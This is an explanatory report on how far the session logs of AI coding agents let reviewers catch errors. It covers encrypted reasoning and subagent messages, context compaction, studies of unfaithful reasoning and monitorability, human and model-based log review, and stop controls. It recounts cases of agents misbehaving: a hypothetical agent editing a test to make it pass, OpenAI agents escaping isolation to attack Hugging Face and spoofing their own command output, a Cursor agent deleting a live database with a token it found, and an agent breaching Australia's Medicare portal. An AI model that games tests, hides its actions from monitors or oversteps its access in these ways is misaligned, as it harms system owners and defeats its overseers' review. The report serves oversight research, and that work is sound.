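The Codex desktop app's Chronicle feature, an optional preview for some Mac users in April 2026, builds memories from what is on the user's screen. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* (2026), it saves them on the user's computer as plain text files that the user can read and edit, and Codex adds relevant ones to later sessions. If the user edits a file after a session, the version that influenced the session may be gone. It is not documented whether Codex cloud tasks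 or Copilot use stored memory in this way, or whether the logs for Devin and Jules list the memories that a session used.

Codex also withholds the model's full reasoning. *Codex Is Still Open Source* explains that the reasoning reaches the user's computer only in encrypted form, which the Codex program stores and sends back to OpenAI's servers with the next request. This applies to Codex on the user's own machine, and how cloud tasks handle reasoning is not documented. Google said that Jules's activity log contained Jules's "thoughts", and GitHub refers to Copilot's "internal monologue", but neither company explains whether that means the full reasoning. Whether Devin's logs include the full reasoning is not documented either.

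Context compression can make a log actively misleading. A model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, known as its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, the software replaces older material with something shorter, a step OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced a model trained to work across several context windows in this way, over millions of tokens in one task. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

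Suppose the user of the rounding agent began with "Round to the nearest cent and don't edit the tests." Three hours later, compaction drops the second half of that sentence, and the agent edits a test. The model may no longer have had the instruction by then, but it is still at the top of the log, so a reviewer will conclude that the agent ignored it. To find out whether the agent ignored the instruction or no longer had it, the reviewer would need the compressed version, which Codex stores as ciphertext too.

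OpenAI compresses the context of the main agent and each subagent separately, so one may keep a rule that another has lost. Some commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, guess that the compressed block is a set of numbers only the model can use, rather than text. If they're right, decrypting the block wouldn't be enough to give reviewers a readable version. There is no documentation of what Copilot, Devin and Jules keep when a session outgrows the context window.

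### Encrypted messages between Codex agents

Until June 2026, a developer who used Codex on their own computer could read what the main agent told its subagents. On 5 June, OpenAI merged pull request #26210, "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", into Codex's public repository (Vaughan, 2026, *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*).

The change applies to starting a subagent, sending it a message and giving it a follow-up task. In the example from *Codex Is Still Open Source*, the log used to contain the instruction "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Now it contains ciphertext instead. OpenAI's server encrypts the instruction before sending it to the user's computer. The Codex program there stores the ciphertext and returns it to the server when it starts the subagent, and the server decrypts it. The program never has the readable text, so no display setting can show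 it.

The encryption reached users on 8 June with version 0.138.0 of the command-line tool. It became hard to avoid on 14 July, when version 0.144.4 made the new messaging system mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* that OpenAI merged a second change, #33030, the same day, which removed the task text from the list of active agents. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna still used the old system, with readable instructions. Vaughan also lists GPT-5.5 as affected, but his evidence is a user's bug report.

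According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, the `hide_spawn_agent_metadata` setting hides options from the main agent, such as which model a subagent should use. Subagents then inherit the main agent's settings. Despite its name, this setting is separate from the change described above.

Much of a subagent's work remains readable, including its commands, their output and its code changes. It is less clear whether its reply to the main agent does. The sample reply in OpenAI's developer guide is also encrypted, but a sample program in the same guide prints the subagents' text as they write it. The result therefore seems to be readable in the subagent's output, even though the copy delivered to the main agent is encrypted.

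Encrypted messages are confirmed only in the local logs of people who run Codex themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* likewise describes an unreadable string in the session history. Whether the change affects what users see in Codex cloud tasks is not documented. An April 2026 copy of OpenAI's documentation says that subagent activity was then visible only in the command-line tool, with the desktop app and editor extension to follow. The passage doesn't mention cloud tasks. If cloud tasks use the same messaging system, their stored logs probably contain ciphertext too, but OpenAI runs both ends of a cloud task and could show users the readable text.

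The missing instruction matters more for finding the cause of a mistake than for deciding whether to merge. Suppose the user asked for prices to the nearest cent and a subagent wrote code that rounds to five cents. The reviewer can see that the diff is wrong without knowing which agent caused the error. But to prevent a repeat, the team needs to know whether the main agent passed on the wrong rule or the subagent misread the right one, and it can't tell without the instruction.

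OpenAI gave no reason in the pull request. Outsiders have suggested that it wants to protect its methods for dividing up tasks, stop competitors from training models on the messages, or prevent anyone from altering messages in transit. Another theory on Hacker News is that OpenAI trains its agents by having them work together, and so treats the messages like private reasoning. All of these explanations are plausible, and the public evidence doesn't favor any of them. Vaughan finds the explanation about competitors the most convincing, but he relies on the forum discussion and the timing of reports about suspected copying.

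In issue #28058, which was still open in mid-July, developers proposed keeping the encrypted message for delivery and adding a readable copy to the log in a second field. One developer's modified version of Codex already does this. The proposal would help, but if the main agent has to write the readable text separately, nobody outside OpenAI could check that it matches the encrypted instruction.

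Vaughan also suggests using a hook, a small script that runs before each tool call, to save the instruction before it is encrypted. He warns that the hook may run too late, and it almost certainly does if the encryption happens on OpenAI's server, as *Codex Is Still Open Source* describes. His more reliable suggestion is to use an ordinary script that starts each agent as a separate session and to save every prompt in a file. The team then has an exact record of what it asked each agent to do, but it has to divide up the work itself.

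The products' documentation does not cover whether a subagent's expanded block in Copilot's log on GitHub includes the main agent's instruction. It also does not cover whether the logs of Devin's child sessions include the parent's messages, or whether Jules's logs include its exchange with its critic.

### Shown in altered form

A reasoning summary is a shortened account of a model's reasoning, shown to the user in place of the full text. It can omit the sentence that matters most. If the rounding agent reasoned that changing the expected price was quicker than looking for the bug, a summary might reduce this to "Updating the discount tests". That summary would be accurate, but it would give a reviewer no reason to look more closely.

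According to OpenAI's guide, its API can return summaries of a model's reasoning, but not when the subagent feature is on. A developer who uses GPT-5.6 with subagents through the API therefore gets neither the full reasoning nor a summary of it. It is not documented whether this also applies to Codex cloud tasks, or whether the reasoning that Copilot, Devin and Jules show on screen is a summary.

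Terminal output can lose text in three places. The agent may request only the last few lines, the software may cut long output before passing it to the model, or the screen may show only a preview. Only the preview is harmless, because the reader can open the rest, as with the long commands that Devin clips. If the software cuts the output sent to the model but stores it in full, the log contains text the model never received. A reviewer may then find a clear warning in the log and wonder why the agent ignored it. It is not documented whether any of the four products does this.

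Devin's log also replaces secrets, such as passwords and access keys, with markers. Since 28 October, each marker has named the secret it matched, and since 9 November it has linked to the matching entry in the user's settings. A reviewer can now see, for example, that an agent used the production password when it was supposed to use the test database, without seeing the password itself. Because the markers refer to stored secrets, the log may still show a password that Devin finds in an old file. There is no documentation of how the session logs for Codex, Copilot and Jules treat secrets.

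Since 19 October, the current step in Devin's work log has shown a summary of what Devin is doing as soon as one is ready, where it used to show "Deciding action". Cognition also announced that status lines "no longer narrate internal housekeeping", but it doesn't define housekeeping. Reviewers don't need to see steps like saving notes. If the term also covers retrying a failed command, they lose a useful sign of trouble, although the command itself should still appear in the activity stream.

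Devin can also edit the messages it posts outside the log, in Slack and Microsoft Teams. Edited Slack messages have carried the word "(edited)" since 26 October. Replaced Teams messages have been available behind a "Show earlier" link since 12 November. If a colleague approved a change because Devin reported that all tests passed, it is worth checking whether Devin has since edited that report.

### Can the reasoning be wrong about the action?

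Even the full reasoning text may not explain what the agent did. A model reads its own reasoning before it writes a tool call, so the text can influence the action. But anything else in the model's context, such as the user's request, the files and earlier results, can also influence the action without being mentioned in the reasoning. Training doesn't necessarily correct this, because a model rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward even if its reasoning gives an incomplete account of how it passed them.

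Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models for faithfulness by giving them the same multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

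The researchers also trained a model in six artificial settings where it could earn a reward by following a hint to a wrong answer. It learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. The rounding agent's choice to edit the test is similar, because the agent would also be taking a shortcut without explaining it.

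These results don't give a rate for coding agents. The models date from early 2025, and models can often answer multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. A long repair is harder to do without writing anything down, because the model has to keep track of files and results over many steps.

OpenAI's later work is more encouraging. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues measured how well an automated monitor could predict features of a model's behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning did better than those that saw only its actions. Most of the leading models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a monitor can learn from the reasoning that something is wrong even if the reasoning doesn't give the full cause.

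The result also applies to full reasoning, which Codex users don't have, so a reviewer with only a summary can't assume that the summary is equally informative. In either form, an admission is much stronger evidence than the lack of one. A sentence such as "I'll change the expected value so that the test passes" is a very good reason to open the diff, but the reviewer still has to look at the test file if no such sentence appears.

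### Product by product

The table lists omissions that vary by product. The Codex entries describe either Codex on the user's own machine or OpenAI's API, and the equivalent for cloud tasks is not documented.

| Omission | Codex, local or API | Copilot | Devin | Jules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Server arranges the final prompt; some instructions published | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
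| Stored memory | Used by Chronicle; readable files | Not documented | Used; display in the log not documented | Used; display in the log not documented |
| Full reasoning | Encrypted | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Subagent exchanges | Instructions encrypted for some models | Subagent's output available; instructions not documented | Child sessions have logs; messages not documented | Not documented |
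| Compressed context | Encrypted | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Reasoning summaries | Not available with subagents in the API | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Shortened text | Not documented | Not documented | Long commands clipped until clicked | Not documented |
| Redacted secrets | Not documented | Not documented | Yes; markers name the secret | Not documented |
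| Rewritten status lines | Not documented | Not documented | Yes, since October 2026 | Not documented |

Codex has the most confirmed omissions partly because its local program is open source, so outsiders can see which fields are empty. "Not documented" in the other columns is not evidence that those products show more.

### Would anyone want a complete log?

One objection to complete logs is that they would be unreadable and would expose secrets. Logs of long sessions would certainly be too long to read just to check a rounding fix. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and OpenAI advertises sessions of several million tokens.

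This is a good argument for summaries, previews and status lines that skip routine steps, but a poor one for withholding the full text. A reviewer can search a million tokens for every mention of `test_discounts.py` in a second, if the log contains those mentions.

The risk to secrets justifies redacting logs and limiting who can open them. It may also justify leaving out some prompts, since people paste customers' details into them. OpenAI's sample settings for exporting Codex events have a separate line for logging user prompts, so a company can presumably decide separately whether to log them. A named marker like Devin's protects the password while keeping most of its value as evidence.

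Neither argument applies to the encrypted subagent instructions, which are usually short, and the software can redact any password they contain. The better argument for encryption is commercial. One Hacker News commenter described dropping a plan to let customers use their own AI accounts, partly because it could have exposed the prompts behind the product and made the product fairly easy to copy. OpenAI may have the same worry. That concern is legitimate, but encryption protects OpenAI while making it harder for customers to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file.

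Compressed context is a similar case. It is short by design, so length is no reason to hide it, although OpenAI may have nothing readable to show if the block isn't text. The full reasoning is long and may leave out what caused the action, which weakens the case for showing it. A reviewer loses more when the log lacks an instruction that one agent gave another, because the second agent acted partly on that instruction, whatever either agent wrote about it afterwards.

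## How well do people and software find errors in a finished session log?

In the rounding example, the session log shows the agent changing the expected price in `test_discounts.py` a minute before the tests pass. But this evidence only helps if the reviewer notices that row among all the others.

### People checking a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people spot an agent's errors from its trace, which shows its plans, actions and summaries, with screenshots. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web to answer questions and run errands, so none of the results come from coding sessions. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

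In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed two.

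The second study is closer to reviewing a finished session, because participants judged answers from tasks that had already ended. They saw the full trace alongside one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations that opened screenshots, or a specification, which was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

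| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each summary was paired with a different set of three tasks, so the table doesn't show which design is best. The participants' explanations are more useful. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said it was because the agent's process looked sensible. The process in the rounding session would also look sensible, since the agent ran the tests, made an edit, ran them again and committed.

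The third study compared the original interface with a new one that linked a specification to highlighted passages in the trace. Each participant judged four finished tasks with each interface, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, spending about five minutes on each task.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
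| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages show that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They also rejected two right answers with the original interface and none with the new one. So the new interface saved some time but didn't help participants catch more errors.

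The last two rows are more worrying. With the original interface, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. Twelve people are too few to be sure of this, but the checklist is a plausible cause. The researchers wrote it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick. Software that builds a checklist from an agent's closing message would have the same problem.

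It's unclear whether reviewers of coding sessions would do better. They can check the work without relying on the trace, by reading the diff and running the tests. But participants in the third study could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Participants still missed almost half of the wrong answers.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises two studies that are closer to programming. In one, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. In the other, 17 developers described their oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb, not full review. The findings don't give a rate of missed errors, but these habits would be poorly suited to finding a single bad row in a log.

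### Do reviewers have the time?

The participants in these studies had an hour free of other work, while reviewers on the job have a queue. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to one such queue at a mid-sized software company, following 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI.

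By the end, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

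The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout the period, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers with twice the work seem unlikely to have read everything as closely as before, though some may have read a change closely and had nothing to add.

Reviewers gave AI-written code no less attention than other code. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first review to the merge. The problem was the volume of code to review. Most of the AI-written code came from Cursor and Claude Code, which developers used themselves, and the company's own agents arrived only near the end. The study is therefore evidence about how much people can review, but it doesn't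 cover the records that background agents leave.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traces of AI received a formal review from another person. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate was below 30 per cent.

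*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Their changes should get more scrutiny, because they are less likely than core members to know which other parts of the project a change could break.

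### What unchanged merge and revert rates show

The merge rate at He and colleagues' company fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers considered almost no change, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly.

These figures are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If hurried reviewers had let through many changes that broke the product, developers would have noticed and undone them. But the merge rate can't measure reviewers' mistakes, because reviewers decide what to merge, and the rate goes up if they become more lenient.

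A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular pull request and decide to undo the whole change instead of patching it. The fault in the rounding fix could go unnoticed, because few customers complain about a cent. Even if somebody noticed, they would probably correct one line in a new pull request, which wouldn't change the revert count. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that with AI use, a developer's reverts rose 1.4-fold while their pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

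He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The researchers had no data on which files each change touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the earlier work, and they call this result suggestive. Counting missed errors properly would require re-examining a sample of merged pull requests.

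### How a language model searches a log

Software can read far more text than a reviewer with a queue of sessions to check. The usual method is to have a language model search the logs for one kind of behaviour at a time. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe using this method on about 1,300 session records, many of them millions of tokens long.

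The investigators first divided each record into pieces that fit into the model's context window. For each piece, they asked the model to list the entries that showed a given behaviour, such as an attempt to deceive people, explain what was happening in each one and rate its importance from 1 to 5. A second agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to the original records where necessary and wrote a report. Finally, the investigators read some of the passages themselves.

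The random sample matters because a model also produces the ratings, and it may give a low rating to something serious. Dividing the records can also make errors harder to find. If an agent's edit to a test is in one piece and its report that all tests pass is in another, a model that sees only one piece at a time can't compare them.

Researchers describe a reader like this with two measures:

precision = real problems flagged ÷ all passages flagged

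recall = real problems flagged ÷ all real problems in the log

Suppose a log contains 10 real problems and the model flags 12 passages, of which 6 are real problems. Its precision is 50 per cent (6 of 12) and its recall is 60 per cent (6 of 10). The reviewer wastes time on false alarms if precision is low, and errors stay in the code if recall is low. Gong and colleagues' method for finding mismatched pull-request descriptions had higher precision than recall.

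Precision also depends on how rare the problem is. If 20 of 1,000 sessions contain a wrongly edited test, a model that finds 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other sessions will flag 18 bad sessions and 49 good ones. Almost three quarters of its alarms are false, and a busy reviewer may start ignoring them all.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision because a person can check every passage a model flags but can't count the problems it missed without a list of the real ones. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) builds such a list from real coding sessions in which a user objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, an agent cleaning up after a session deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. The benchmark hides the objection and tests whether a model can identify the decision from the earlier log. The answer key describes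 the decision and its effect, and gives the smallest set of passages needed to see the problem.

This is a clever use of the record, because users' complaints show which decisions mattered to them. But the list contains only decisions that somebody noticed, so a model could do well on it and still miss the same things that people miss.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their investigation, published in August 2026, is a rare detailed account of using software to read a very large record of agents' work. OpenAI had been running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent attacks a program to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software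 packages. About 700 then helped attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

The agents' records showed behavior that a score could not reveal. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't check how an agent obtained its flag, so a calculated flag would have passed. The agents held back only because they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts. Coding benchmarks can have a similar fault. If the agent's copy of a project includes later commits, it can look up the official fix in the version history and get the same score as if it had solved the problem.

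The records also help explain failures, because a score alone does not show whether an agent lacked skill or faced an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that cheated had usually been given one of these tasks.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the records. They ran 12 searches of the kind described above. The model made the task possible, but it and its helpers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read much of what several searches had found, including the one for agents evading security checks.

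Their check for missing records is worth copying. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by keyword. They picked random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack, they found the writers of 3, so most of the relevant transcripts were evidently missing from the set. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of 6, which means the first search had missed at least half of the writers it could have found. This is one of the few concrete measures of recall in the investigation.

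OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set. With this set, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely writer for 6 more. A company could test its own archive the same way, by picking 100 agent commits at random and looking for the session behind each.

The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts didn't record those times. They looked for commands that had printed the current time and estimated the times of the actions in between. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds. The method was much less accurate where known times were scarce, and the largest error was about nine hours.

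### Where the software went wrong

The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for a while. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

In one case, an agent in the attack used stolen credentials to open a malicious draft pull request in a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding commit message. The analysis agent described the episode without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first may have exaggerated, because other agents had approved the pull request. Both analysis agents had accepted the attacker's point of view. Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian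 Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Searches also tend to find only the behaviour they target. An early search for deception missed that agents had been falsifying the output of their own commands by interfering with the process that receives commands on their machine. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". A new search for tampering found at least 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent. It still missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had founded the message board.

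This is an important exception to the rule that terminal output is better evidence than the agent's own account, because the recording software worked properly but the agent had given it false output. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments by agents that were taking a hacking test and believed a scorer would read their transcripts, so the 7 per cent figure can't be generalised to ordinary coding sessions. These cases are still another reason to rerun important tests on a clean machine that the agent could not have altered.

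The investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden falsification or explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July. They also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. That model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack, and the rest apparently ran on an internal OpenAI model. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt saw no strong reason to suspect sabotage by the agents that helped this time, but doubts that this will remain true.

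OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered events from 26 June to 13 July and left out later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. Within that scope, the broad account seems reliable because the investigators could compare the message board with the transcripts. The individual anecdotes are less certain because the investigators couldn't read every transcript closely enough to confirm them.

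### Asking the agent about its own work

A reviewer of a single coding session can get similar help on a smaller scale by asking one of Devin's read-only side chats a question, such as why the agent edited the test. According to Devin's guide, a side chat can't run commands, so if the reviewer asks whether all 340 tests pass, it can only look for evidence that they ran. Since 6 November 2026, older side chats have stayed in the session's list after a reload, according to Devin's release notes, so the reviewer can compare an earlier answer with the log.

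An answer from the same agent isn't independent evidence, because if the agent misread the request, the misreading affects its answer as well as its tests. If the agent decided early on that the shop rounds to five cents, it will probably explain the edited test as a necessary correction. The explanation may be convincing because it fits everything else in the session.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20 of 100 sessions contain an error, and an independent reader finds 70 per cent of them, missing 6. Now suppose that half of the errors come from the agent misreading the request, and the reader is a model that misreads it in the same way. The model finds 7 of the other 10 errors and none of the misreadings, so it misses 13. Its review may look as careful as the independent reader's, and will sound just as confident.

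A separate session or another company's model would probably reduce this overlap, especially if the reviewer gives it the original request and the diff but not the agent's closing message. The Hugging Face investigation relied on OpenAI's models for its analysis, so it is hard to judge from that work how much this helps.

The wording of the question also matters. A reviewer who asks "Is the fix correct?" has to take the verdict on trust, but can check the answer to "Which commands ran after the last edit, and where are they in the log?" in seconds. When reviewers use a side chat to search the log like this, it matters much less whether the agent is independent.

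### Devin Review

Devin Review, Cognition's tool for reviewing pull requests, works on the finished code. It reports possible problems and can group the changed files into chapters, which a reviewer can mark as viewed one by one. This should help with a large pull request, although marking a chapter as viewed doesn't prove that the reviewer checked it.

Since 13 November, its search has skipped collapsed files by default, whereas Ctrl+F in a Devin session includes collapsed tool output. Reviewers used to searching the session log might not expect this. For example, a search for "18.00" in a pull request could return nothing because `test_discounts.py` is collapsed. The filter menu has an option to include collapsed files, and the tool saves the choice.

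Since the same date, Cognition has also shown teams how many of Devin Review's findings were fixed, rejected or ignored. If people consider each finding carefully, the share they fix is a rough measure of precision. A setting added a day earlier controls whether Devin automatically fixes these findings in pull requests from its own sessions. When it is on, a finding may be marked fixed only because one of Cognition's agents accepted another's report.

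None of these counts include the errors that Devin Review missed, so they don't measure its recall. A team can estimate recall by planting known faults in practice pull requests, such as a test with a wrong expected price, and counting how many of them Devin Review finds. It could also give the same pull requests to its human reviewers for comparison.

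## What can live watching do that later review cannot?

In the rounding session, someone watching at 14:04 could have seen the agent change the expected price and stopped it. That would have saved a few minutes, but a reviewer who finds the edit an hour later can still reject the pull request before any customer pays a wrong price. But once the script had emailed invoices to 40 customers, a reviewer could only send an apology. Someone watching might have prevented the emails if they had understood the command in time and the product had let them stop it.

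### Stopping, steering and taking over

Steering means giving a new instruction to a session while it runs. Taking over means that the user works on the agent's machine personally.

As of May 2026, users can steer Copilot by typing into a prompt box, but Copilot acts on the message only after finishing its current tool call. If the call is a ten-minute test run, the message may wait ten minutes. If it is a script that emails 40 invoices, all 40 go out first. Each message also uses one premium request from the user's allowance. The log viewer has a separate "Stop session" button, but GitHub's guide doesn't specify whether it interrupts a running command.

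Devin's guide advises users to intervene early. They have to stop the session before they take over, and can then type commands, edit files and use the browser on Devin's machine. The guide warns that simultaneous edits can conflict, and tells users to explain their changes when they resume the session. A user who isn't sure that a step is wrong can ask in a side chat first, but the main session keeps running while they read the answer.

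In July 2026, Google let users correct Jules through the chat box while it worked, for instance by asking for an empty string where the code returned "None". Google's *Managing tasks and repos* also describes a pause button.

When OpenAI launched Codex in May 2025, it promised that developers would "soon be able to provide guidance mid-task". In April 2026, Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Task Application* described commands to start a cloud task, check its status, show its diff and apply its changes, but none to stop it.

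| Product and date | Steer | Stop or pause | Take over the machine | When the instruction takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, May 2026 | Prompt box | "Stop session"; "Cancel Job" in JetBrains and Eclipse | Not mentioned | Steering: after the current tool call; stopping: not specified |
| Devin, November 2026 | Stop and redirect | Yes | Shell, editor and browser, after stopping | Not specified |
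| Jules, July 2026 and undated pages | Chat box | Pause button | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Codex cloud, April 2026 | Not mentioned in Vaughan's guide | No command in Vaughan's guide | Not mentioned in Vaughan's guide | Not specified |

A team that relies on a stop button should test it on a harmless command, such as a script that prints a number every second for five minutes. If the numbers continue after someone clicks the button, it stops the agent from choosing its next step but doesn't stop that command.

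### Harm that a rejected pull request doesn't undo

Rejecting a pull request keeps the agent's code out of the project, but it doesn't restore data the agent deleted from a live database or recall a message or password it sent to another machine. The owner can replace the password, but anyone who received the old one may already have used it. Rejection also doesn't recover money already spent, including the cost of the session. Codex can make up to four attempts at a cloud task in parallel, and Vaughan reports that the cost rises in proportion, so a user who rejects all four results still pays for them.

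Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that outside developers had built on its models, and judged 0.8 per cent of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude judged each call from its content and context, without seeing the rest of the developer's system. The share also varies widely between jobs. An agent that answers customers' letters may do something irreversible every few minutes, whereas one that repairs a pricing function on an isolated machine may never be able to.

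A background agent's access depends partly on what the user has connected. If a user logs into a service through Devin's browser, for example, Devin stays logged in for the rest of the session. The user can also ask Devin to save the browser's state and, after approving a one-time update, start later sessions already logged in. This saves time, but a session meant only to fix a rounding error may then have access to the shop's customer accounts.

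On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took about nine seconds, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

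In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the agent used the API, which carried them out immediately.

PocketOS's customers lost reservations and couldn't find records for people arriving to collect cars, Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) described how the company rebuilt bookings from payment histories and calendars, starting with only a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the data, but the 30 hours of disruption couldn't be undone.

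Unlike the four products' sessions, this one didn't run on a remote machine, and the agent had a token that a well-configured cloud task wouldn't contain. But giving a cloud agent a similar token creates a similar risk. A person watching live would probably have seen the deletion but not stopped it, because someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through fewer than 40 words in nine seconds.

Railway's response helped later review more than a better stop button could have. It now holds every deletion for 48 hours, including those made by programs. A reviewer who finds a deletion in the log can undo it only within that period, so how soon the review happens matters as well as how careful it is.

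### The Medicare portal

Reviewers can also be months late. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test of its capabilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often Codex would do such a thing in a customer's cloud task, but the documents that the Australian government released in November record the delay unusually precisely.

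OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

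| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia sees the email | 11 September | 84 |
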